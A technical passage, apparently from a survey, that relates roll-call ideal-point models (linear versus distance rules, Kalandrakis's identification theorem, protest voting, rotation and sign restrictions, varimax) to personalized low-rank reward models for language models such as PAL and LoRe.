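| Distance, x = 2 | 73% | 73% | 50% |

No linear weight makes the 200-word response the favorite, because preferring it to the shorter one requires a positive w and preferring it to the longer one requires a negative w. If a developer fits the linear model to someone whose ideal length is 200 words, the best-fitting weight is zero, so the person seems not to care about length. The distance rule, however, cannot represent someone who really doesn't care about length, since no value of x makes all three responses equally good.

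For roll calls, squared distances reduced to a formula that is linear in the person's position, but not in the trait. For responses of length a and b, and a person at position x, the difference in reward is 2(a − b)x − (a² − b²). The roll-call model has a free intercept for each vote, which absorbs a² − b². A linear reward with length L as its only feature has no such term. If the developer adds L² as a second feature, gives it a weight of −1 for everyone and gives each person a weight of 2x on L, the linear model becomes the distance model. Letting people have their own weights on both L and L² covers every row of the table, but adds one more number to estimate per person.

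Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, point out that the two rules coincide when all the points lie on a sphere, because the squared terms are then equal for all responses and cancel. For example, suppose a short, a medium and a long response lie on a circle at −60°, 0° and 60°. A person whose weights point towards 0° gives them rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so a linear model can represent a taste for medium length if it uses two dimensions for length. Two fitted dimensions can therefore reflect a single trait that people want in different amounts.

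### Any votes fit any ideal points

Roll-call votes cannot show which rule is right, and they give no information about ideal points unless the analyst assumes a fairly specific rule. Kalandrakis (2006), in *Roll Call Data and Ideal Points*, proved that for any voting record and any ideal points, even on a single axis, there are policy alternatives and strictly concave utilities that explain every vote perfectly. On a single axis, strict concavity means that each further step away from the ideal point lowers a legislator's utility more than the step before. It allows a legislator to dislike moves to the left more than equal moves to the right.

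A small case shows why. Let the first roll call offer a choice between policies at −1 and 1, and the second a choice between −2 and 2. A legislator votes for 1 and then for −2. If utility is symmetric, the legislator votes for the nearer policy, so the first vote puts the ideal point to the right of 0 and the second puts it to the left. Without noise, the votes contradict each other. But they are consistent with an ideal point at 0 if the legislator's utilities are as follows:

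| Policy | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −5 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −6 |

Utility falls by 2 and then 3 over the steps to the left, and by 1 and then 5 over the steps to the right. A third roll call can have alternatives at −3 and 3, with utility dropping as steeply as necessary on whichever side the legislator rejects. The same construction works for any number of votes and any ideal point between −1 and 1, and it works for all legislators at once because each has their own utility function. The alternatives in this example lie outside the range of the legislators' ideal points, but Kalandrakis shows that when ideal points differ, one alternative on every roll call can lie within that range.

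To illustrate this, he took six senators whom a version of NOMINATE had placed on a left–right axis using 675 votes from the 108th Senate. He then moved the most extreme senator of each party to the far left and the two most moderate senators to the far right. By the theorem, these new positions can account for all six senators' choices on the 675 votes without error.

### What the assumed utility and errors contribute

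The usual estimates are still identified because identification is relative to a model, and the usual models rule out lopsided utilities. Under quadratic utility, a legislator is more likely to vote for the nearer alternative, so each vote is evidence about which side of the midpoint between the two alternatives the legislator is on. We can then order the legislators by combining many votes with different midpoints.

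The estimated distances between legislators depend on the assumed distribution of errors. Suppose that on votes of one kind, three legislators vote yea 50%, 73% and 95% of the time. If the errors are logistic, the gap between the second and third legislators is about twice the gap between the first and second. The ratio is 1.7 if the errors are normal, and about six if they follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces many more extreme shocks. Votes with a wide range of midpoints can in principle show which curve fits best, but only if the linear formula inside the curve is correct. Without errors, the votes would show the order of the legislators but almost nothing about their spacing.

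Kalandrakis accepts that estimated positions can still summarize well who votes with whom. Two senators with nearby estimates do vote alike. The theorem affects the claim that they vote alike because they want similar policies, since that claim depends on an assumption about utility that we cannot confirm from the votes.

### What the response texts add

The theorem assumes that the researcher does not know where the alternatives are. Developers are better placed because they have the text of both responses, and Kalandrakis also worked out how much can be inferred when the alternatives are known. On a single axis, the option a person rejects can never lie between their ideal point and the option they choose. Someone who prefers 200 words to both 100 and 300 must have an ideal length between 100 and 300 words. This conclusion requires only concave utility and the order of the three lengths.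 If utility is also symmetric, the ideal length must be between 150 and 250 words.

However, a developer can count a response's words but must estimate its position on a latent dimension, which depends on the matrix V. With one dimension and 4,096-entry embeddings, V can assign any scores to 4,096 responses, or 2,048 pairs, if their embeddings are linearly independent, so the theorem applies in full to a dataset of that size. PRISM and Community Alignment are much larger, so V cannot place all of their responses freely. If a flexible neural network replaces V, it may take far more data before the texts constrain the scores at all.

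Using the raw embedding as the policy space would not help either. With several dimensions, Kalandrakis's condition requires that, in every subset of a person's choices, at least one rejected option lie outside the region spanned by the ideal point and the chosen options. In 4,096 dimensions, a rejected response will almost never fall inside that region, so the choices rule out almost nothing.

The texts therefore reduce the theorem's force to the extent that the developer trusts the map from text to position. The developer can check the map by measuring positions independently. Kalandrakis suggests asking experts to place policy alternatives on a scale. If there is only one axis, the experts need only agree on the order of the alternatives. People could order responses by formality in the same way, without saying which they prefer.

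### When both extremes oppose the center

Legislators sometimes vote in a way that the usual rules cannot represent, and the resulting estimates can be badly wrong. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who entered the House in 2019, supports the Green New Deal and abolishing the immigration agency ICE. Yet Voteview, the website that publishes NOMINATE scores, ranks her as only the 29th most liberal of the new House Democrats in that Congress.

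The reason is a handful of votes on which she voted against her party. On one spending bill she was the only Democrat to vote nay, while only ten Republicans voted yea. NOMINATE treats such a vote as strong evidence of conservatism. Moving her towards the center makes the vote less surprising and barely worsens the fit to her other votes, because moderate and left-wing Democrats vote the same way on most bills. Raising the probability of one vote from 0.3% to 3% improves the log-likelihood by as much as lowering the probability of about 230 other votes from 99% to 98% worsens it.

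Ocasio-Cortez's allies Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib originally had more liberal scores than she did. Then the four were the only Democrats to oppose an emergency funding bill for the border, voting with all but three Republicans. Lewis (2026) explains in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* that this vote and others like it moved the other three's scores towards hers. He wrote the post in 2019, and its tables have since changed.

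Under quadratic utility, a member on the far left should support any bill that moves policy a little to the left, since the status quo is even farther from the member's position. These members instead voted no, apparently because the bill was not close enough to what they wanted. Republicans also voted no, because the bill moved policy too far left for them.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, use an unfolding model that allows for this. It starts with four hidden responses, because a member can vote nay from the left, yea from the left, yea from the right or nay from the right. Adding up the two yeas and the two nays gives a probability of yea that peaks at a point c and falls on both sides. For a yes-or-no vote, their formula simplifies to

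odds of yea = e^h · cosh(s(x − c)/2) / cosh(3s(x − c)/2)

where h sets the height of the peak, s sets how sharply support falls, and cosh(t) = (e^t + e^(−t))/2. With h = s = 1, a member at the peak votes yea with probability 73%, one who is 1 unit away on either side with probability 57%, and one who is 3 units away with probability 12%. If c lies far outside the range of the members, only one side of the peak matters, and the curve looks like that of an ordinary roll-call model.

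Duck-Mayr and Montgomery fitted this model to 846 roll calls by 438 members of the 116th House. It moved the four Democrats from among the moderates to the most liberal positions in the chamber. The log-likelihood was −34,595, compared with −37,308 for the model of Clinton and colleagues, a large gain for one extra parameter per roll call. Nearly 17% of the roll calls had a curve that rose and then fell. In votes simulated without this pattern, the two models' estimated positions had a correlation of 0.999, so the extra flexibility did little harm.

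The unfolding model has been worked out only for one dimension, and its likelihood can have several peaks because a nay may come from either end of that dimension. It also explains the defections entirely by ideology. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, keep the standard rule but add a probability of protest voting. When at least 90% of the majority party votes yea, each member of that party has a personal probability ρ of voting nay regardless of the bill's content. The probability of a yea is then (1 − ρ) times its value under the standard rule. Two equally liberal members can therefore differ in how often they vote against their party, as Ocasio-Cortez and Barbara Lee do.

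In the 117th House, the standard model ranked the six members of the Squad, the progressive group around Ocasio-Cortez, between 56th and 187th most liberal. When the model also allowed for protest votes, they were six of the seven most liberal members. Very few votes produced this change. Fowler and Lewis estimate that fewer than 1 in 500 roll-call votes since the late 1880s were protests. Adding more ideological dimensions to the standard model did not have the same effect.

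Both models correct the Squad's scores, but they give different explanations for its members' votes. To choose between them, Fowler and Lewis compared the scores with estimates of ideology from campaign donations. In 7 of 10 Congresses, their scores correlated more highly with the donation-based estimates within the majority party than the unfolding scores did. This support is modest, and donors may care about things other than ideology. But the donations are evidence from outside the votes, which Kalandrakis's theorem suggests is needed to choose between the models.

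Better prediction would not necessarily settle such disputes. In *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) place legislators and bills in one space and let the probability of a yea fall as the distance between them grows. They simulated two parties, each with a majority of 70 members and a minority faction of 10. NOMINATE and the standard Bayesian model classified votes accurately but merged the four groups into roughly two blocs, while the distance model separated them. On real votes from the 118th House, the distance model's predictions were about as good as the standard model's. Models that predict similarly well can therefore still differ in which legislators they place close together.

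Annotators who compare two responses see both options, so they are less likely than legislators to judge one option by itself. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are closer to the Squad's votes, because a person may reject a response for being too blunt or for not being blunt enough. A comparison can have the same problem if one option is off the axis. For example, committed annotators on both sides of the abortion debate might prefer a refusal to discuss it over a balanced answer. A linear model with one political dimension would fit this pair as if politics had little effect on the choice.

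### Ideal points and learned distances in reward models

A model that predicts choices from distance must define how to measure it, and weighting every feature equally is rarely plausible. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shoe buyer who might want one material at $50 and another at $200. With ordinary distance, the best material cannot depend on the price. They therefore estimate a matrix M along with the person's ideal point u, and measure the squared distance to an item z as (z − u)ᵀM(z − u). The diagonal entries of M set how much each feature matters, and the off-diagonal entries let features interact. If M gives no weight to some combination of features, the choices cannot reveal the person's ideal amount of it.

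Estimating M for each person separately would take a lot of data. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, let everyone share M while keeping their own ideal points. The difference between the squared distances to items a and b is then

aᵀMa − bᵀMb − 2uᵀM(a − b)

The first two terms are the same for everyone, and the last is linear in the features, with weights −2Mu that differ from person to person. This is the L² construction again, with a shared quadratic part and a personal linear part.

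With d features, M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and each ideal point has d, so ten features give 55 and 10. One person would have to supply at least 65 measurements, whereas 55 people could supply 11 each. These figures assume that people report exact differences in distance. Actual choices are noisy and show only which item a person prefers, so more of them are needed. Canal and colleagues also show that the number of different items must exceed d(d + 1)/2 + d. A 4,096-entry embedding would require over 8 million responses, so a developer would have to use a much smaller set of features or restrict M to a low rank.

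Sharing M also has a drawback, because the model then lets people differ in the length they want but not in how much they mind a different length. It makes the same predictions for two people whose ideal is 200 words, even if one is strict about it and the other is relaxed.

*PAL* replaces M with a neural network. In its distance version, Chen and colleagues pass both the response and the person's ideal point through a shared network f and measure the distance between the results. This can correct for a poor choice of scale. If length is measured in words, someone with an ideal of 200 likes 100 and 300 equally. On a logarithmic scale, 300 is closer to 200 than 100 is, so the same person prefers 300. If f can change the scale, the data help decide which one to use. But this brings back some of Kalandrakis's problem, since the responses' positions must again be estimated.

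The weights that mix *PAL*'s K prototypes into an ideal point are non-negative and sum to one. Take two prototypes with ideal lengths of 100 and 300 words, and suppose f leaves the scale alone. A person halfway between them has an ideal of 200 words. Averaging the two prototypes' rewards gives the same result, because

½(L − 1)² + ½(L − 3)² = (L − 2)² + 1

and the added 1 cancels in any comparison. If the prototypes instead had the linear rewards L and −L, the average would be zero, and a person halfway between them would be indifferent to length. A weight of one half can therefore mean a taste for medium responses or no taste at all, depending on the rule.

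*PAL*'s other version uses an inner product and gives every response vector a length of one. This puts the responses on a sphere, where, as Massimino and Davenport noted, linear and distance rules agree. Chen and colleagues tested this version on summaries of Reddit posts, with a majority of people preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. It was right 93% of the time for people in the training data and 92% for new people after ten comparisons each. A shared model trained with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, was right 59% and 55% of the time, respectively. This shows the value of personalization, but it isn't evidence for ideal points. Nobody in the test wanted a medium-length summary, so a linear model with one signed weight per person could represent all of these tastes.

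### Why the sign of the weights matters

*LoRe* restricts the weights as *PAL* does but uses the linear rule, so each person's reward is a weighted average of B basis rewards. The model is linear in the personal weights but need not be linear in the embedding. Bose and colleagues allow a small neural network to compute the basis rewards, so one of them could learn to peak at 200 words.

Now suppose that there is one basis reward and that response A scores higher than B on it by Δ. Persons 1 and 2 have log-odds of w₁Δ and w₂Δ for choosing A. If they have opposite tastes, one of these numbers is positive and the other is negative, so

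(w₁Δ)(w₂Δ) = w₁w₂Δ² < 0

Since Δ² is positive, w₁w₂ must be negative, which is impossible if both weights must be nonnegative. With signed weights, w₂ = −w₁ is enough. *LoRe* also requires the single weight to equal one, so everyone gets the same reward.

A second basis reward solves the problem. If the two rewards are s and −s, a person with weights p and 1 − p has the reward

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s

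The factor 2p − 1 goes from −1 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1, so it behaves like a signed weight. This is why *LoRe* needed a second column to match the signed model on the artificial personas.

The general case is similar. Because the weights sum to one, the first weight is one minus the others, and the personal reward can be written as

R₁ + w₂(R₂ − R₁) + … + w_B(R_B − R₁)

A model with B basis rewards is therefore a shared reward plus B − 1 personal dimensions. Representing K signed dimensions takes K + 1 basis rewards, rather than 2K, if people's weights are bounded. Across papers, a *LoRe* model with three basis rewards should be compared with a signed model with two dimensions.

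The limit matters most for new users, whose weights are estimated with the basis rewards held fixed. The model can't represent a taste stronger than its most extreme mixture, so it will understate the preferences of a new user who cares about formality more than anyone in the training data did. Signed weights have no such ceiling, but they are hard to estimate from few comparisons. If a new user picks the more formal response ten times out of ten, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. A developer who uses signed weights therefore has to penalize large ones, and with only ten comparisons, the size of the penalty will largely determine the estimated strength of the user's taste.

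## Fixing scale, rotation and sign

After choosing a rule that turns positions into choices, a researcher still has to decide where the axes lie, which way they point and what units to use. More votes don't settle these choices, because a vote depends only on how a person's coordinates combine with an item's. Two fitted models can therefore make identical predictions but have different values for every coordinate.

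### One prediction, many sets of coordinates

Take a legislator at x = (1, 0.5) and a roll call with discrimination vector β = (2, −1) and intercept α = 0. Then β·x = 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and with logistic noise the legislator votes yea with probability 82%. In a reward model, x could be an annotator's weights and β the scores VᵀΔ of a response pair. The following changes all leave the prediction at 82%:

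| Change | x | β | α | β·x − α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (2, −1) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shift everyone by 3 on the first axis | (4, 0.5) | (2, −1) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Reverse the first axis | (−1, 0.5) | (−2, −1) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Turn by 90 degrees | (−0.5, 1) | (1, 2) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Double the first coordinate, halve the second | (2, 0.25) | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Add the second coordinate to the first | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, −3) | 0 | 1.5 |

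All of these are cases of one rule. Let A be any invertible D × D matrix, meaning one whose effect can be undone, and let c be any shift. Replace x, β and α by

x* = Ax + c

β* = (A⁻¹)ᵀβ

α* = α + β*·c

Then β*·x* = βᵀA⁻¹Ax + β*·c = β·x + β*·c, and subtracting α* leaves β·x − α. The same A and c apply to every legislator and roll call, so the probability of the whole table of votes is unchanged.

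Clinton and colleagues explain the problem by noting that moving or turning the space leaves all distances unchanged. Luque and Sosa (2022), in *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*, likewise derive the problem for shifts, rotations and reflections. But the transformations in the last two rows of the table change distances. Suppose three legislators sit at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The one at the origin is closer to the second than to the third. If we multiply every first coordinate by 4, the second moves to (4, 0), and the one at the origin is now closer to the third.

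This is consistent with the model, in which legislators vote by distance, because the yea and nay positions are unknown too. For any β* and α*, we can find two policies that produce them under ordinary distance by placing the policies on a line parallel to β* with their midpoint on the indifference hyperplane. Which of two colleagues is closer to a legislator therefore depends on the relative units of the axes, which the votes do not determine. We can still tell from the votes who is on which side of a hyperplane, or whether one legislator lies inside the triangle formed by three others, since no invertible change of axes affects either.

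### How many restrictions are needed

The matrix A has D² entries and the shift c has D, so a researcher has to remove D² + D = D(D + 1) degrees of freedom. Clinton and colleagues report the matching conditions that Douglas Rivers derived in 2003, which call for D(D + 1) linearly independent restrictions on the ideal points. Fixing D + 1 legislators at known positions supplies that many. On one axis, a researcher could put the liberal senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. Two axes require three legislators who do not lie on one line, because otherwise the space could still stretch away from that line. Eight dimensions require nine legislators, with 72 fixed coordinates in total.

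A common alternative is to standardize the ideal points. Setting their mean to zero fixes the location but not the scale, as Jackman points out in comments on Gelman's blog post *Ideal point models*. Setting their standard deviation to one fixes the scale. These are the two restrictions a one-dimensional model requires, but the mirror image of a solution also satisfies them. The model is therefore only locally identified, meaning that no nearby solution fits equally well but the mirror image does.

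With more than one axis, standardizing leaves the rotation undetermined as well as the signs. In D dimensions, requiring mean zero, unit variance and no correlation between axes gives D + D(D + 1)/2 restrictions. That leaves D(D − 1)/2 rotation angles to fix, which is one in two dimensions and 28 in eight.

The low-rank reward model has the same K(K + 1) degrees of freedom, although it has no free intercept. Eldagla and colleagues show that replacing V by VR and every weight vector w by R⁻¹w changes no prediction, for any invertible K × K matrix R, which accounts for K² of them. The other K arise because each person's weights are split into a common part w̄ and a departure δ_u. Adding a constant vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves each person's total unchanged.

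Researchers who observe distances need fewer restrictions, because a stretched space would no longer match the distances. Bakker and Poole (2011), in *Bayesian Metric Multidimensional Scaling*, turned the agreement rates between members of the 90th US Senate into distances and placed the senators in a plane. They needed three restrictions, whereas a two-dimensional roll-call model needs six. They set both of Senator Hill's coordinates and one of President Johnson's to zero, treating Johnson as an extra senator. Four solutions still fit equally well, because either axis could be reversed.

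### Are there eight solutions in two dimensions?

Jackman deals with location and scale with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the votes. He gives every legislator the same prior, a normal distribution with mean zero, variance one on each axis and no correlation between axes. He then counts eight equivalent solutions in two dimensions, because each axis can be reversed and the two can be swapped (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). In D dimensions the same reasoning gives 2^D × D! solutions, which is 48 in three dimensions and over ten million in eight.

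Jackman's count of eight solutions is too low unless something else singles out the axes. His prior is spherical, so the plausibility of a position depends only on its distance from zero, which doesn't change when we turn the axes. If the prior on the discrimination vectors is spherical too, like the one Luque and Sosa recommend, a normal distribution with the same large variance in every direction, then we can turn people and items together by any angle. Turning the example by 45 degrees gives x = (0.35, 1.06) and β = (2.12, 0.71). Their product is still 1.5 and their lengths are unchanged, but this solution isn't among the eight.

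The equivalent solutions therefore form two full circles, one of rotations of the original and the other of rotations of its mirror image. A legislator's plausible positions form a ring around the origin, whereas Jackman's figures show eight separate peaks. Eight solutions remain if a further criterion favors some axes over others but treats the favored axes alike, as a prior with heavy tails on each coordinate separately would. If the criterion also distinguishes between the two axes, as Bakker and Poole's restriction on Johnson does, four solutions remain.

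| What the researcher has fixed in two dimensions | Equivalent solutions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Every shift and invertible change of axes |
| Location and scale, with spherical priors on people and items | Every rotation and reflection |
| Also a pair of axes, but not their order or signs | 8 |
| Also which axis comes first | 4 |
| Also both signs | 1 |

The second row will apply to many developers of reward models who never chose a prior, because weight decay, a standard training penalty on the squared size of the parameters, has the same effect as a spherical normal prior. If developers apply it to both V and the personal weights, it fixes the units but leaves every rotation equally good. Eldagla and colleagues penalize only the products Vw̄ and Vδ_u, which leaves every invertible R equally good.

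### Reference people, reference items and predictors

The most direct remedy is to fix the positions of D + 1 reference people, which means three legislators in two dimensions. This does not worsen the fit, because some invertible change of axes and shift carries any triangle of legislators onto any other. For the same reason, the researcher cannot tell from the votes whether the three assigned positions are sensible. Fixing a fourth legislator can worsen the fit, so it tests whether the four assigned positions are compatible.

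The choice of people used to fix the scale matters. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, note that NOMINATE ranks Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of Democrats in the 116th House, because of her protest votes. A researcher who placed her at −1 to mark the left end of the scale would find more than two-thirds of her party to the left of that point, although the order of the members would not change.

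Fixing someone's position also hides the uncertainty about it. Bakker and Poole observe that this uncertainty unavoidably passes to the other points. For example, if two senators' positions each have an independent standard error of 0.1 and we fix one of them, that senator's error becomes zero and the other's grows to 0.14. Annotators are therefore poor reference people, because each makes far fewer choices than a legislator does, which leaves their positions more uncertain. A model with eight personal dimensions would use nine of them to fix its axes.

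Jackman prefers reference items because researchers often know more about a bill's subject than about who represents each end of a second dimension. He chooses a roll call that should separate legislators on the first axis only, and uses a prior to make its discrimination vector positive on that axis and zero on the other. This rules out swapping the axes or reversing the first. With spherical priors, it also stops the axes from rotating, because the first axis must point along that vector. The second axis can still be reversed, so a second reference roll call fixes its sign.

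In D dimensions, a staircase of zeros in the item vectors, together with sign restrictions, also fixes rotation and sign. One item has a nonzero entry only on the first axis, another only on the first two, and so on, which takes D(D − 1)/2 zeros and D signs. As long as the chosen vectors are linearly independent, some rotation always produces this pattern, so the model fits equally well whether or not the items measure what the researcher thinks they do. Suppose the researcher picks the roll call with β = (2, −1), believing that it concerns only the first dimension. Setting its second entry to zero rotates the axes so that β = (2.24, 0) and x = (0.67, 0.89). The prediction is still 82%, but the first axis is now a mixture of the two original ones. As with people, extra restrictions make the assumption testable. For example, a model that gives ten bills zeros on the second axis will fit worse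 if those bills do depend on it.

A weak reference item causes a different problem, because the angle of its β is imprecise. If the standard error of β is 0.25 in each direction, the angle is uncertain by about 6 degrees when β has length 2.24, but by about 27 degrees when it has length 0.5. This uncertainty carries over to every person's coordinates.

Developers of reward models can write their own reference items. For example, they could write two responses that differ only in formality, then constrain VᵀΔ to be positive on the first axis and zero on the others. They would have to assume that the embedding difference reflects only formality.

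Information about people can also fix the signs. Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, analyzed the votes of 29 US Supreme Court justices. They modeled a justice's expected position as d₀ + d₁z, where z is 1 if a Republican president nominated the justice and −1 if a Democrat did, and required d₁ to be positive. This puts conservatives on the right without relying on any one justice. Requiring a single justice to be on the right works for someone clearly conservative, such as Antonin Scalia, but not for a centrist such as Sandra Day O'Connor, whose position near zero is compatible with both orientations of the axis.

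To check the restriction, Bafumi and colleagues suggest plotting the plausible values of the restricted quantity. If the values are all well above zero, the restriction has separated the two mirror images, but if they are bunched near zero, it has split one of them. They decided against coding every case in advance as liberal or conservative and forcing all discrimination parameters to be positive, because such codings contain errors that a model could otherwise reveal.

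A predictor can define an axis as well as set its sign. For instance, a researcher can require the first axis to follow party and the others to be unrelated to it. The first axis then has a clear meaning, but that meaning comes from the researcher. In preference data, an axis defined by annotators' country would be a country axis even if tastes differed mostly within countries.

### Aligning fits before averaging them

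Researchers can also leave the axes unconstrained during estimation and align the results afterwards. Bafumi and colleagues do this for location and scale in one dimension. In their model, a justice at position *a* votes conservatively with probability σ(γ(a − b)), where *b* is the point of indifference and γ the discrimination. For each simulated set of parameters, they compute the mean m and standard deviation s of the positions and replace *a* by (a − m)/s, *b* by (b − m)/s and γ by γs. They have to use the same m and s for *b* as for *a*, because centering *b* on its own mean would change the predictions.

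To fix the signs, a researcher can choose one fit as a target, correlate each axis of a new fit with the same axis of the target, and reverse the new axis if the correlation is negative. Bakker and Poole used this method on 100,000 simulated configurations of the 90th Senate. It works only if the axes can't turn or swap, which their restriction on Johnson's coordinate ensured. Otherwise, the researcher needs a Procrustes rotation. Let X be the matrix with one person's coordinates in each row, and T the target. The method finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes the sum of squared differences between XQ and T. The singular value decomposition XᵀT = LSMᵀ gives Q = LMᵀ. The researcher must then apply the same rotation to the discrimination vectors.

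Averaging training runs without first aligning their axes can give wrong predictions. Suppose one run gives x = (1, 0.5) and β = (2, −1), and a second gives the same solution with the first axis reversed, x = (−1, 0.5) and β = (−2, −1). Both predict a probability of 82%. The averages are x = (0, 0.5) and β = (0, −1), which predict 38%. If the second run had reversed both axes, the averages would all be zero and the prediction would be 50%.

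Averages over simulated parameters go wrong in the same way. If the simulation samples both mirror images equally often, every position averages zero, and a legislator whose position is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one image appears to have a standard deviation of about 1. Jackman finds that this seldom happens with a single strong dimension, because the mirror images are so far apart that a simulation started with Democrats on the left never crosses over. With a weak second dimension, the solutions overlap and the simulation moves between them. He calls the resulting inferences "technically correct but substantively misleading". Averaging can thus make a real second dimension seem absent.

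Aligned fits take on the target's axes, which may be arbitrary. Alignment also makes unrelated fits look more alike, especially with few people and many dimensions. If the researcher allows any shift and invertible change of axes, two fits that place three people in a plane will nearly always match perfectly, even if both are noise. A fairer test is to compute the alignment from some people and measure agreement on others.

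Runs can also differ because their searches reached different solutions. Bakker and Poole started searches from 1,001 random points, and only three reached the best solution or one of its reflections. The rest stopped at worse solutions, some of which fit almost as well. Rotation cannot reconcile solutions that make different predictions, so researchers should compare the predictions before aligning the solutions.

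### When the data do single out axes

Although every rotation has fitted equally well so far, Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that data can sometimes favor one. Many textbooks conclude otherwise from a result that T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin proved in 1956, which assumes that people's positions follow a normal distribution. By a theorem of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, the normal distribution is the only one for which independent coordinates look the same from every angle. If the coordinates are independent and not normal, the cloud of points looks different from different angles, and these differences can reveal the axes.

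Varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958, is a popular way to look for them. If the coordinates have equal variance and no correlation, varimax finds the rotation that maximizes the sum of their fourth powers. A point at (1, 0) contributes 1 to this sum. After a 45-degree rotation, it lies at (0.71, 0.71) and contributes 0.5. Varimax therefore tends to produce axes that pass close to many of the points far from the center.

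Whether these are the true axes depends on the kurtosis κ, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. A normal distribution has κ = 3, and distributions with heavier tails usually have more. Rohe and Zeng prove that if the coordinates are independent and each has κ above 3, varimax recovers the axes from unlimited data, except for their order and signs. A formula from Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, shows why. For two axes with unit variance and the same κ, turning them by an angle θ gives an expected sum of fourth powers per person of

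6 + 2(κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

| Distribution on each axis | κ | True axes | Axes turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavy tails) | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Normal | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Two equal camps at −1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With normal coordinates, sampling noise alone determines which axes varimax returns. The last row is more worrying because it shows that strong polarization can make varimax return the wrong axes. If people split into two equal camps on each of two independent issues, they form four groups at the corners of a square. Varimax runs its axes through the corners, so each axis mixes the two issues equally.

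Rare tastes are more likely to meet the condition on κ. Rohe and Zeng prove that a variable has κ above 3 if it is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time (but not always). If fewer than one annotator in six cares about receiving answers in verse, and the rest have no preference, that dimension meets the condition. A dimension on which nearly everyone has a moderate preference may not. Sparsity among the items can also help, because a researcher can apply varimax to discrimination vectors. For example, legislators may have opinions on every issue while most bills concern only one.

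Plotting each pair of dimensions helps check whether the axes are recoverable, a method Rohe and Zeng trace to Louis Leon Thurstone. If they are, the points tend to form streaks radiating from the center, and varimax lines these streaks up with the axes. If the points form a round cloud instead, any choice of axes may be arbitrary. Rohe and Zeng find streaks in data recording which words appear in 300,000 *New York Times* articles.

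The theorem requires the coordinates to be independent, but people who like formal answers may also like long ones. If they do, varimax can't return formality and length as separate axes, because it only considers axes along which people's positions are uncorrelated. Rohe and Zeng also assume that the expected data are linear in the latent positions, whereas in roll-call and reward models they are a nonlinear function of those positions. The argument about shape still applies to the estimated positions, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't automatically carry over.

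Varimax also needs enough people. Han and Zhang show that, for a fixed κ above 3, the number needed grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions. Below that rate varimax fails, even if every position is known exactly except for the rotation. The number sufficient for their guarantee also rises as κ approaches 3, and errors in the estimated weights bring κ closer to 3. If half of the variance in the weights is independent, normally distributed error, a true κ of 6 falls to 3.75, and the number of people in their guarantee can rise as much as sixteenfold. They don't know whether that many are necessary, but weights estimated from a few dozen choices per person are a poor starting point.

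Eldagla and colleagues suggest varimax for developers who need interpretable axes. They first find the principal axes of the personal departures Vδ_u, along which people vary most, and then rotate them. This is an improvement because the result doesn't depend on the arbitrary columns of V. But the method produces axes for every dataset, even when the departures form a round cloud, so a developer still has to look for streaks and check whether the axes reappear in a new sample of annotators.

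### Weights that sum to one

*LoRe*, a low-rank reward model, requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. These constraints rule out most changes of axes, but they don't fix the basis rewards on their own. Eldagla and colleagues describe the loss of identifiability as a drawback of dropping the constraints.

Suppose there are two basis rewards, R₁ and R₂, and every annotator's weight p on R₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Define two new basis rewards:

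R₁* = 0.8R₁ + 0.2R₂

R₂* = 0.2R₁ + 0.8R₂

An annotator with weight p on R₁ has the same reward under the new basis with weight q = (p − 0.2)/0.6 on R₁*. As p goes from 0.3 to 0.7, q goes from 0.17 to 0.83, so the weights are still non-negative and sum to one. Every prediction is the same, but R₁* is a blend of the original two.

The personal rewards lie on a line segment between the two basis rewards, and any longer or shorter segment that still contains them all would fit equally well. With three basis rewards, the segment becomes a triangle. The basis is unique, apart from its order, if we also assume that each basis reward has at least one pure type, an annotator who puts all their weight on it. A smaller triangle would then exclude at least one annotator, and a larger one would have a corner with no annotator at it.

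These pure types serve the same purpose as Rivers's reference people, but the researcher doesn't have to name them in advance. A model with K basis rewards has D = K − 1 personal dimensions, so its K pure types are the D + 1 people needed to fix the axes.

Fitting the model cannot confirm this assumption, because a larger triangle with no pure types would predict the same choices. The assumption is also strong, because few people care about only one thing. *LoRe* computes its weights with a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. These weights can approach zero but never reach it, so a fitted model contains no exactly pure types. Anyone who interprets a *LoRe* basis reward as the values of a real group should check whether any annotators come close to it.

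### What to report from a low-rank reward model

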